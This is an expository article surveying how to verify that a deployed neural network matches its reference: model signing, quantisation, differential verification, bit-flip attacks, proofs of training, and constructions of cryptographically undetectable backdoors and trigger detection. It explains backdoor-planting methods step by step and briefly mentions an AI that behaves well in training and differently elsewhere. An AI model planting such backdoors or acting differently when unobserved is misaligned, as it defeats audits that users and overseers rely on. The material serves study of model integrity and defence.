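A model usually consists of several files, such as weights and configuration settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists every file with its hash and adds one signature covering the whole list. To verify a model, the user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry coalition CoSAI, notes that separate hashes let a computer process large files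 in parallel and let users check only the files they need.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* in July 2026, the leader of the signing project said that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, had also begun to work with signatures. He said that automatic checks, in which PyTorch and similar software would refuse to load a model with an invalid signature, were still in the future. For now, users mostly have to check signatures themselves.

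### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. The OpenSSF podcast mentions tampering even earlier, by interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state from which training later resumed. Of the possible stealth attackers that Tyukin and colleagues list, signing stops someone who passes on altered copies of a finished model, but not a developer who edits the model before anyone signs it.

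Anyone who steals a private key can sign a modified model, and users will see a valid signature. The signing format therefore supports Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates so that makers do not have to guard a key for years. Users also have to check who signed a model, because a familiar name does not prove who made it. Security researchers have demonstrated this by uploading malicious models to the repository Hugging Face under the name of Llama, Meta's model family.

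An attacker could also alter the model's files on disk after the check, so CoSAI advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it into memory. This does not protect the copy in memory. A signature on the model's files also does not cover the program that runs them, so an attacker who controls that program could add a trigger without changing the weights.

### Why converted models fail the comparison

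Many owners *quantise* a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, describe a common method that replaces each weight $w$ in a layer by the whole number

$$\hat w = \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\text{largest absolute value in the layer}}{2^{Q-1} - 1},$$

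where $Q$ is the number of bits. In one of their examples, a layer has the weights −1, 0, 0.8 and −0.2. With four bits, the step $s$ is 1/7 and the stored numbers are −7, 0, 6 and −1. When the network runs, it multiplies them by $s$ and uses −1, 0, 0.857 and −0.143. Nobody has tampered with the model, but its hash no longer matches.

Compilation, which translates a model into instructions for particular hardware, also changes the file. A compiler may merge layers or add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding errors.

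If the conversion always gives the same result, the auditor can repeat it on the reference model and compare the hashes of the two converted files. This detects any edit made before or during the deployed model's conversion and is much easier than proving anything about the network's behaviour. The method fails if the conversion program is secret or its results vary. It also takes a lot of computation if the conversion included retraining, which often follows *pruning*, the removal of weights that seem unimportant.

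The maker can instead sign a statement that one model is a quantised version of another, but anyone relying on that statement has to trust the maker. OpenSSF plans to combine such statements with the model's signature in version 2 of its format.

When a model is built directly into hardware, a program can sometimes prove that the circuit matches the original model. *EquivFusion* (2026) compared a design written in PyTorch with the resulting circuit of logic gates. It proved that the two always gave the same result with 8-bit numbers, but found a mismatch when the designers extended the outputs to 32 bits.

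### Subtracting the two networks

When exact comparison is impossible, the auditor can ask whether the two models behave alike. Let $f$ be the reference model's score for a label and $f'$ the deployed model's. Equivalence verification tries to prove that

$$|f'(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a region } X.$$

In the one-neuron example, the deployed score is the reference score plus $\max\{1000\,\langle x, x'\rangle - 950,\, 0\}$, where $x'$ is the trigger's feature vector and has length 1. Subtracting the reference score leaves only the added neuron's output. Since $\langle x, x'\rangle$ is at most 1 in the unit ball and equals 1 only at $x'$, the difference reaches its maximum, 50, only at the trigger. A verifier that maximises the difference therefore finds both the modification and the trigger without knowing about either in advance.

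Nothing would guide a gradient search towards the trigger still, but a verifier succeeds because it calculates how large the neuron's output could be anywhere in the region. Most verifiers work with boxes instead of balls. In the smallest box around the unit ball, the difference generally reaches its maximum at a corner and exceeds 50, so the neuron is still easy to find.

The equivalence proof has to cover a large region, because proofs limited to small balls around validation inputs would miss the neuron, just as local robustness certificates do.

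The auditor also has to choose the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose a legitimate quantisation changes the score by at most 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.5, the auditor accepts the legitimate version and rejects the one with the added neuron. But if the trigger already lies close to a decision boundary, an attacker might need to shift the score by only 0.05 and could stay within the tolerance.

### Why verifiers compare neuron by neuron

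An ordinary verifier can attempt this proof if the auditor joins the two models into one network that outputs their difference, but the bounds are usually very loose. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which one neuron computes $\max\{2.1x, 0\}$ and its rounded version computes $\max\{2x, 0\}$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Taken separately, their outputs range from 0 to 2.1 and from 0 to 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a maximum difference of 2.1, although the outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

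Paulsen and colleagues introduced *differential verification*, which bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart, layer by layer. If the outputs of one layer are $h$ in the reference model and $h' = h + d$ in the deployed model, and the next layer's weights are $W$ and $W'$, then the difference at the next layer, before the ReLU and apart from any change in the thresholds, is

$$W'h' - Wh = W'd + (W' - W)\,h.$$

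The first term carries forward the earlier differences, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers. In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.1, so their outputs do too.

If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero in every layer, so the proof is immediate. ReluDiff completed it in less than a second. ReluVal and DeepPoly, two leading verifiers for single networks at the time, both failed. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly could not have completed the proof even with unlimited time.

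The same calculation finds the added neuron at once if nothing else has changed. The auditor can pair it with an imaginary neuron in the reference model whose weights are all zero. Every other difference is zero, so the bound on the final score is 0 to 50 over the whole ball. But the auditor could also have found this neuron by comparing the weights directly. Differential verification is more useful when a conversion has changed most of the weights slightly, but the terms in the formula are then non-zero throughout the network, which loosens the bounds.

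### What differential verifiers can handle

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. The table shows how many equivalence properties each tool proved within 30 minutes per problem. The average times count a time-out as 30 minutes.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Region | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by the better single-network tool | ReluDiff's average time |
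|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | ranges of flight situations | 123 of 142 | 69 | 5.6 min |
| Recognising activities from phone sensors | 500 | ±0.1 per input, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.3 s |
| MNIST digits | 300 | ±3 of 255 grey levels per pixel | 100 of 100 | 47 | 0.3 s |
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | ±3 grey levels per pixel | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.8 s |
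| MNIST digits | 4,096 | ±3 grey levels per pixel | 22 of 100 | 0 | 24 min |
| MNIST digits | 4,096 | any values for three pixels | 100 of 100 | 100 | 3 s |

The image regions in these tests are far too small to expose a planted neuron because each covers only slight variations of one picture. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so dividing a large region into many small ones is feasible.

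Later tools improved the bounds. *NeuroDiff* (2020) replaced some of ReluDiff's constant bounds with sloping lines, and *DiffRNN* (2020) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, which tracks how the differences depend on the inputs. In tests on networks before and after pruning, VeryDiff proved 150 properties on 300-neuron aircraft networks and 352 on MNIST networks, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the MNIST networks, 110 against 62. An auditor who suspects tampering needs counterexamples as well as proofs, because a failure to prove equivalence may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

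VeryDiff's advantage shrinks as the two networks' weights differ more. In the worst case, proving equivalence is as hard as proving properties of a single network. Teuber and colleagues showed that this is still true when the auditor requires only that the labels match, rather than that the scores be nearly equal.

Two similar classifiers will almost always disagree about some inputs close to a decision boundary, so the requirement of equal labels rarely holds over a large region. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, that the deployed model must agree wherever the reference model's confidence is at least $\delta$. They define confidence by the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A confidence of $\delta$ for one label implies that its score leads every other score by at least

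$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$, this is about 2.2. If the conversion changes each score by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the label stays the same.

VeryDiff proved this property 77 times on networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, compared with 18 times for α,β-CROWN. On problems that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. The regions tested were boxes covering a range of ordinary input values, rather than small areas around single data points. But for a few networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the reference model's confidence exceeded 99.99999%, which guarantees very little.

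An attacker can exploit the confidence threshold by choosing a trigger that the reference model is unsure about. The trigger doesn't have to resemble any real input, so it may well produce low confidence. A bound on the scores themselves would still expose the neuron.

Probabilistic methods can also miss the added neuron. *SimCert* (2026) certifies that a compressed network probably behaves like the original, but the added neuron fires too rarely on random inputs to affect such a probability.

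Researchers have also applied differential bounds to two runs of the same network on neighbouring inputs, as the earlier check for steep changes in the score requires. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to this problem. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tighten the bounds by separating cases in which a neuron's value rises between the two runs from those in which it falls. They tested their tool on 817 problems, including some involving traffic-sign classifiers, but it cannot settle every case.

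### Proofs that cover many possible weight changes

An owner may want a guarantee before knowing exactly how the weights will change. A verifier can provide one by treating each weight as a range instead of a fixed number. The earlier classifier with three neurons is a small example. Its score is $h_1 - h_2 - 0.6$, where $h_1 = \max\{x_1 + x_2,\,0\}$ and $h_2 = \max\{x_1 - x_2,\,0\}$. At the input (1, 0.8), $h_1$ is 1.8 and $h_2$ is 0.2, so the score is 1.0 and the answer is "A". Suppose every weight may change by up to 0.05, while the threshold of 0.6 stays fixed.

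1. Each first-layer neuron can change by at most $0.05 \times (1 + 0.8) = 0.09$, so $h_1$ is at least 1.71 and $h_2$ at most 0.29.
2. The output weights lie between 0.95 and 1.05 for $h_1$ and between −1.05 and −0.95 for $h_2$.
3. The score is therefore at least $0.95 \times 1.71 - 1.05 \times 0.29 - 0.6 = 0.72$, and the answer stays "A".

If quantisation moves no weight by more than 0.05, this proof covers every way of rounding the weights, including one chosen by an attacker. It applies only to the input (1, 0.8). A verifier can let the input vary as well, but the bounds become looser. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds ModelStar, a method for handling weight changes, to an existing verification tool.

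The same approach also applies to changes made to a model in memory after its signature has been checked. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program without direct access to the model's memory reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip so often that charge leaks and some stored bits flip. Flipping one bit of an ordinary 32-bit weight can change it from 0.5 to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Quantised weights have a limited range, but Zhang and colleagues cite work in which flipping a single well-chosen bit was enough, on average, to attack a quantised network.

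BFAVerifier tries to prove that no bit-flip attack can succeed for inputs in a given region. If one bit flips, an 8-bit weight of 85, for example, can become 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. Checking every altered network would be slow, because a network with a million such weights has eight million single-bit variants. BFAVerifier first replaces the possible values with a range, here −43 to 117, and bounds the network's output. The range also contains values that no single flip can produce, so the tool can divide it into smaller ranges. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses an exact mixed-integer program.

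Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights of four to eight bits, and attacks that flipped one to four bits. Their range method was up to 30 times as fast as checking the variants one by one. The tool proved that most of the untampered networks in the benchmark were safe from these attacks.

BFAVerifier assumes that the attacker can change only a few weights, by default one. Planting a complete neuron in a 30-dimensional feature space would require setting dozens of weights to chosen values, so BFAVerifier's proofs do not cover an attacker who can write to memory freely. Against such an attacker, the owner could periodically recompute the hash of the weights in memory, using a program that the attacker cannot alter.

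### Checking the training instead of the model

A buyer who ordered a new model from an outside company has no trusted copy to compare it with. If the buyer specified the data and the training program, they can try to check that the company used them.

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. This takes as much computation as the original training. It also requires controlling every random choice and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because tiny rounding differences can grow during training until the two sets of weights no longer resemble each other.

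The company can reduce the computation needed by saving checkpoints and letting the buyer repeat only some of the stages between them. Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Random spot checks are likely to catch a company that skipped most of the training, but they can easily miss a single edit. If training has 1,000 stages and the buyer repeats 50 at random, the chance of including the stage with the edit is only 5%. Later training may leave the planted neuron unchanged, since a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data has a gradient of zero. The buyer can do better by repeating the stages in which the weights changed most, but an attacker could respond by spreading the change over many stages.

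A cryptographic proof of training can cover every step. The company produces a short proof that the published weights result from the agreed program and data, and the buyer checks it without repeating the training. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the data and weights secret. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about a month, and training usually needs many passes. Checking the proof took 0.13 seconds, however many steps it covered.

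A model can contain a backdoor even if it comes with a perfect proof of this kind. Training normally starts from random weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for certain training methods, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The trainer still uses the right data and runs every step of the program correctly, so a proof that covers only those steps is valid.

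The buyer therefore has to verify the random numbers too, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do so. The buyer can supply them, the trainer can prove that they came from a proper random source, or several servers can generate them jointly. In a simple version of the joint method, each server picks a number and publishes its hash, then reveals the number only after all the hashes are public. Adding the numbers, with wrap-around at a fixed maximum, gives a random result as long as at least one server is honest and all of them reveal their numbers.

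These checks work when the company only supplies computing power. If it also chooses the data or designs the training program, it can use those choices to plant a backdoor, and the proof will show only that the company followed them. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

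## When cryptography makes a backdoor undetectable

A dishonest company that trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for several kinds of classifier. Digital signatures and encryption rely on similar assumptions, so an auditor who could always find these backdoors could also break some important cryptography. The results assume the auditor has no trusted copy of the model, since comparing the two files bit by bit would reveal any edit.

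### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition uses three programs. *Train* is the honest training program that the buyer expects the company to run. *Backdoor* is the company's dishonest version, which outputs a classifier and a secret key. *Activate* uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The key can turn almost any input into a trigger, unlike the one-neuron stealth attack described earlier, which has a single trigger.

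In the game, a referee tosses a coin and runs either Train or Backdoor. The auditor knows how both programs work, but not the key. The auditor examines the resulting classifier and guesses which program produced it. Let $h$ be a classifier from Train and $\tilde h$ one from Backdoor. If the auditor's test $A$ outputs 1 when it indicates a backdoor, its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right|.$$

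The advantage ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter $n$, such as the key length. "Negligible" means that, as $n$ grows, the advantage eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other fraction of this form.

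In the black-box version of the game, the auditor can only query the classifier, while in the white-box version the auditor gets every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can also run the classifier on any input.

The backdoor in the earlier four-pixel classifier does not meet either version of undetectability. Anyone who reads the program can see the extra rule. An auditor who can only query the classifier could try 6.25 million images, with pixel values spaced 0.02 apart, and at least one would trigger the rule.

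### A signature check inside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each. The backdoor acts only if the number of non-negative coordinates in every group is odd or even as chosen. For $n = 100$, a given input has about a one in $10^{30}$ chance of matching a random list of choices, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. However, anyone who reads the weights or sees enough altered inputs can learn the list.

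A digital signature solves part of this problem. The attacker keeps a private key for signing and builds the matching public key, which can only check signatures, into the classifier. The classifier then treats its input as three parts: $w$, which is most of the input, a code $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

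For example, an attacker could write a 512-bit signature and one more bit for $y$ into the lowest bits of 513 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, each number would change by at most 1/255. The whole change would have a Euclidean length of at most 0.09, compared with a limit of 0.5 in the usual robustness tests.

Any input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ must contain a valid signature, so an auditor who finds one without the private key has forged a signature. In a secure signature scheme, an efficient program can do this only with negligible probability, so queries to the two classifiers return the same answers. The construction works for any training method and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

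Reading the weights does not help the auditor find a trigger, because they contain only the public key. Seeing other triggers does not help either, since each signature is valid only for its own input. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. But the auditor may notice that the network contains a signature check, and could then be sure that the model has a backdoor without being able to produce an input that activates it. The backdoor is therefore not white-box undetectable.

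### A secret in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to *random Fourier features*, a training method that fixes its first layer at random and adjusts only the second. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

The method draws each coordinate of the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same method except when drawing the $g_i$.

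1. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$, which is the key.
2. The attacker draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5 or 3.5. In every other respect, the vectors follow the bell curve.
3. The attacker trains the weights $w_i$ honestly on the agreed data.
4. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to an input.

Adding $s$ shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does the total, and the answer flips unless the total was almost zero.

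The attacker's vectors $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". If $s$ has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows $s$ can find the layers by computing the inner product of each $g_i$ with $s$. Without $s$, an auditor has to tell the layered vectors from ordinary ones, which is a version of the *Continuous Learning With Errors* problem.

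Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these lattice problems efficiently, and they base much of the newest encryption on them. An efficient test for the backdoor would contradict this belief, because anyone given vectors of unknown origin could train the second layer on top of them, run the test on the finished classifier and learn whether the vectors were layered. The spectral signatures method therefore cannot find this backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

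Two weaknesses limit this backdoor's usefulness to an attacker. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the original from the changed version to get $s$, then use the backdoor or prove that it exists. The key is also long. With 10,000 input coordinates, one parameter choice in the theorem gives a key that changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. The attacker can make the key shorter, but the proof then depends on a lattice problem in fewer dimensions.

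In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. This is plausible because a change of length 20 is large for this classifier, which computes almost unrelated features for two inputs only 0.5 apart.

The white-box proof also needs the first layer's weights to come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that pre-trained networks do not meet this condition, because nobody can write down the distribution of their weights.

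### Robust classifiers and their doubles

Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier. An attacker with a white-box undetectable backdoor for that method can produce a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore regard undetectable backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. When testers can only query the classifier, the obstacle affects every training method, because an attacker can add the signature check to any classifier.

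When the weights are available for inspection, undetectable backdoors are a problem only for training methods that allow them, which excludes any method whose classifiers are easy to certify. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier can certify the honest classifier on most inputs, for every change up to some length $r$. If the backdoor key changes inputs by less than $r$, the verifier can never certify the backdoored classifier on an input where the key works, because a change within the certified range alters the classification. The verifier can therefore be used to tell the two classifiers apart efficiently, so the backdoor is detectable.

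A buyer can guard against such backdoors by insisting on certificates. In the CIFAR-10 example, no sound verifier would certify the backdoored classifier for changes of length 0.09. A complete verifier would eventually return a counterexample, but it would have to forge a signature first. Breaking a typical signature scheme takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. In practice the verifier would time out, and the buyer could reject the model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. The buyer would also reject hard-to-verify models that have no backdoor, so this policy works best with networks trained to be easy to verify, such as those that limit how much each layer can stretch its input.

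The theorems therefore rule out an efficient test that finds every backdoor, for the training methods and kinds of access they cover. They leave open a proof about a particular model, a search that takes exponential time, and tests that catch less careful attackers, as many detectors in the TrojAI programme did. They describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they do not establish that a backdoor with a short key is safe from a determined auditor.

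### When unlimited computation does not help

An auditor with exponential time could find the 2022 backdoors. With random Fourier features, for example, the auditor could try every possible key $s$ and check whether any fits all the vectors. If the vectors were drawn honestly and there are enough of them, almost certainly no key will. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that largely withstands even this kind of search.

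The networks take whole numbers as inputs. The first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller number, $m$, of outputs, and the later layers can neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector $z$ that the matrix maps almost to zero. For any input $x$, the network then gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$, although the two inputs are far apart. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which two nearby inputs get different outputs. An attacker might use it to make a system treat two different images as the same.

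An honest matrix also has vectors like $z$. If each input is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, the layer maps $2^n$ possible inputs into $m$ dimensions, so some pairs must land very close together, at roughly $2^{-n/m}$ times the usual distance. With $n = 3{,}072$ and $m = 100$, that factor is less than a billionth. An auditor with unlimited time would find such pairs in both honest and backdoored networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the attacker can find them quickly.

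The guarantee is weaker in that Bogdanov and colleagues only limit the advantage of any test to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In this example, that is 0.18, which is far from negligible. Increasing the ratio of $n$ to $m$ would reduce it, but slowly.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

The signature check would also be white-box undetectable if the attacker could disguise it completely. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieved this for models that companies *obfuscate* before release. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand, and a company might use one to protect trade secrets or private training data.

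The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Valid signatures exist even if nobody can find them, so adding a signature check changes the classifier's output on some inputs. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and indistinguishability obfuscation alone cannot hide the check.

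Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The honest company converts its trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a rule to the circuit before obfuscating it. The rule acts only if the lowest bits of the input contain both a valid signature and a seed that expands into a stored string $R$. The attacker makes $R$ by expanding a secret seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits.

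The argument that nobody can detect this rule has three steps.

1. No efficient test can tell $R$ from a truly random string, so replacing $R$ with one would make no noticeable difference.
2. A truly random string almost certainly has no seed, because only $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings have one. For $\lambda = 128$, the chance is at most one in $2^{128}$.
3. Without a seed, the rule can never act, so the circuit gives the same output as the honest one on every input. Once both circuits are the same size, the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable.

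The backdoor is also non-replicable because each trigger needs its own signature. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt.

The construction assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow to use on a real network. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, unlike ordinary networks. A buyer could avoid this backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

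| Backdoor | Models it applies to | Undetectable to an auditor with | Assumption behind undetectability | Can someone who sees a trigger make more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | any | queries only | one-way functions | no |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | that method only | all weights | hard lattice problems | yes |
| Obfuscated circuit (Kalavasis and colleagues) | any, if then obfuscated | all weights | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | no |
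| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | networks with such a layer and limited stretching | all weights and unlimited time, up to a small advantage | none | yes |

None of these results covers an ordinary pre-trained network whose weights the auditor can read. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a 2024 design that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. No efficient program can find the backdoor's triggers, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable in the white-box setting.

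### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this task as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
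2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function and can draw further inputs, but cannot compare it with the other function. The attacker has to choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception at $x^*$ and "plant" a backdoor by removing it, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

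A defender with unlimited computation can check for a trigger by relearning the function. They label a random sample of inputs with the function they received, learn a new function from the sample, and use it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the received function's answer, they report a trigger. This works because, if a backdoor affects very few inputs, the samples will usually contain none of them.

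How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the class's *VC dimension* $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of ½ and $1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, their method uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and, with enough votes, fails at most about 0.15% of the time. The general method takes exponential time, but the defence is efficient if an efficient program can learn the class from random examples.

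Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Christiano and colleagues showed that the defender only needs to count the questions on the branch that the suspicious input follows, provided that input bits are normally independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the original and altered trees each have 1,000 branches and the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{60}$. If the trigger's branch has $j$ questions in the original tree and $k$ in the altered one, at least one input in $2^{j+k}$ follows both branches and gets a changed answer, so $j + k$ is at least 60. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a branch of 30 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger's branch in the altered tree is almost certainly longer than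 30 questions, which reveals the backdoor.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for a function class as rich as all circuits of moderate size. In this attack, the original function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same answers everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing usable about the answer there. The attacker then stores the opposite answer for $x^*$ and obfuscates the whole program. The defender can run the program on $x^*$ but cannot tell whether the original would have given the same answer, or even that the program treats $x^*$ specially.

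It is unclear where real neural networks fall between decision trees and obfuscated circuits. The positive results also require the trigger to be drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose it differently. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the case that motivated their work, an AI system that learns to cooperate in training and behave differently elsewhere, since nothing makes that system's trigger random.

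### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

In all of these constructions, the attacker writes the function or controls its random numbers. An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. The theorem in Kaneko's October 2026 preprint concerns a trigger rule $V$, where $V(x) = 1$ means that $x$ is a trigger. This rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

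The proof turns the attack into a learning program. Let $S$ be the attacker's set of labelled examples and $\text{Train}(S)$ the model that results from it. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ gives the planted response to input $x$. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

is a program that predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoored model misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, $h_S$ is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The program depends on the secret rule only through the labels in $S$, so a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and expect equally good results. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker's own training cannot install it either.

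In one of Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule had the form

$$V(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512,$$

where only the attacker knew $w$. In the simple version, $w$ picked out one of the 16 numbers. In the hard version, $w$ was a list of 16 random numbers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model as the attacker, with the same number of examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. The table shows the range of accuracy over the four models on new inputs, where guessing gives 0.5.

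| Trigger examples | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82–87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not truly cryptographic. Ordinary neural network training fails to learn it, but another efficient method might succeed. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem for the kind of training that attackers use.

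Defenders were also about as accurate as attackers on three published attacks. Attackers scored 0.86 and defenders 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

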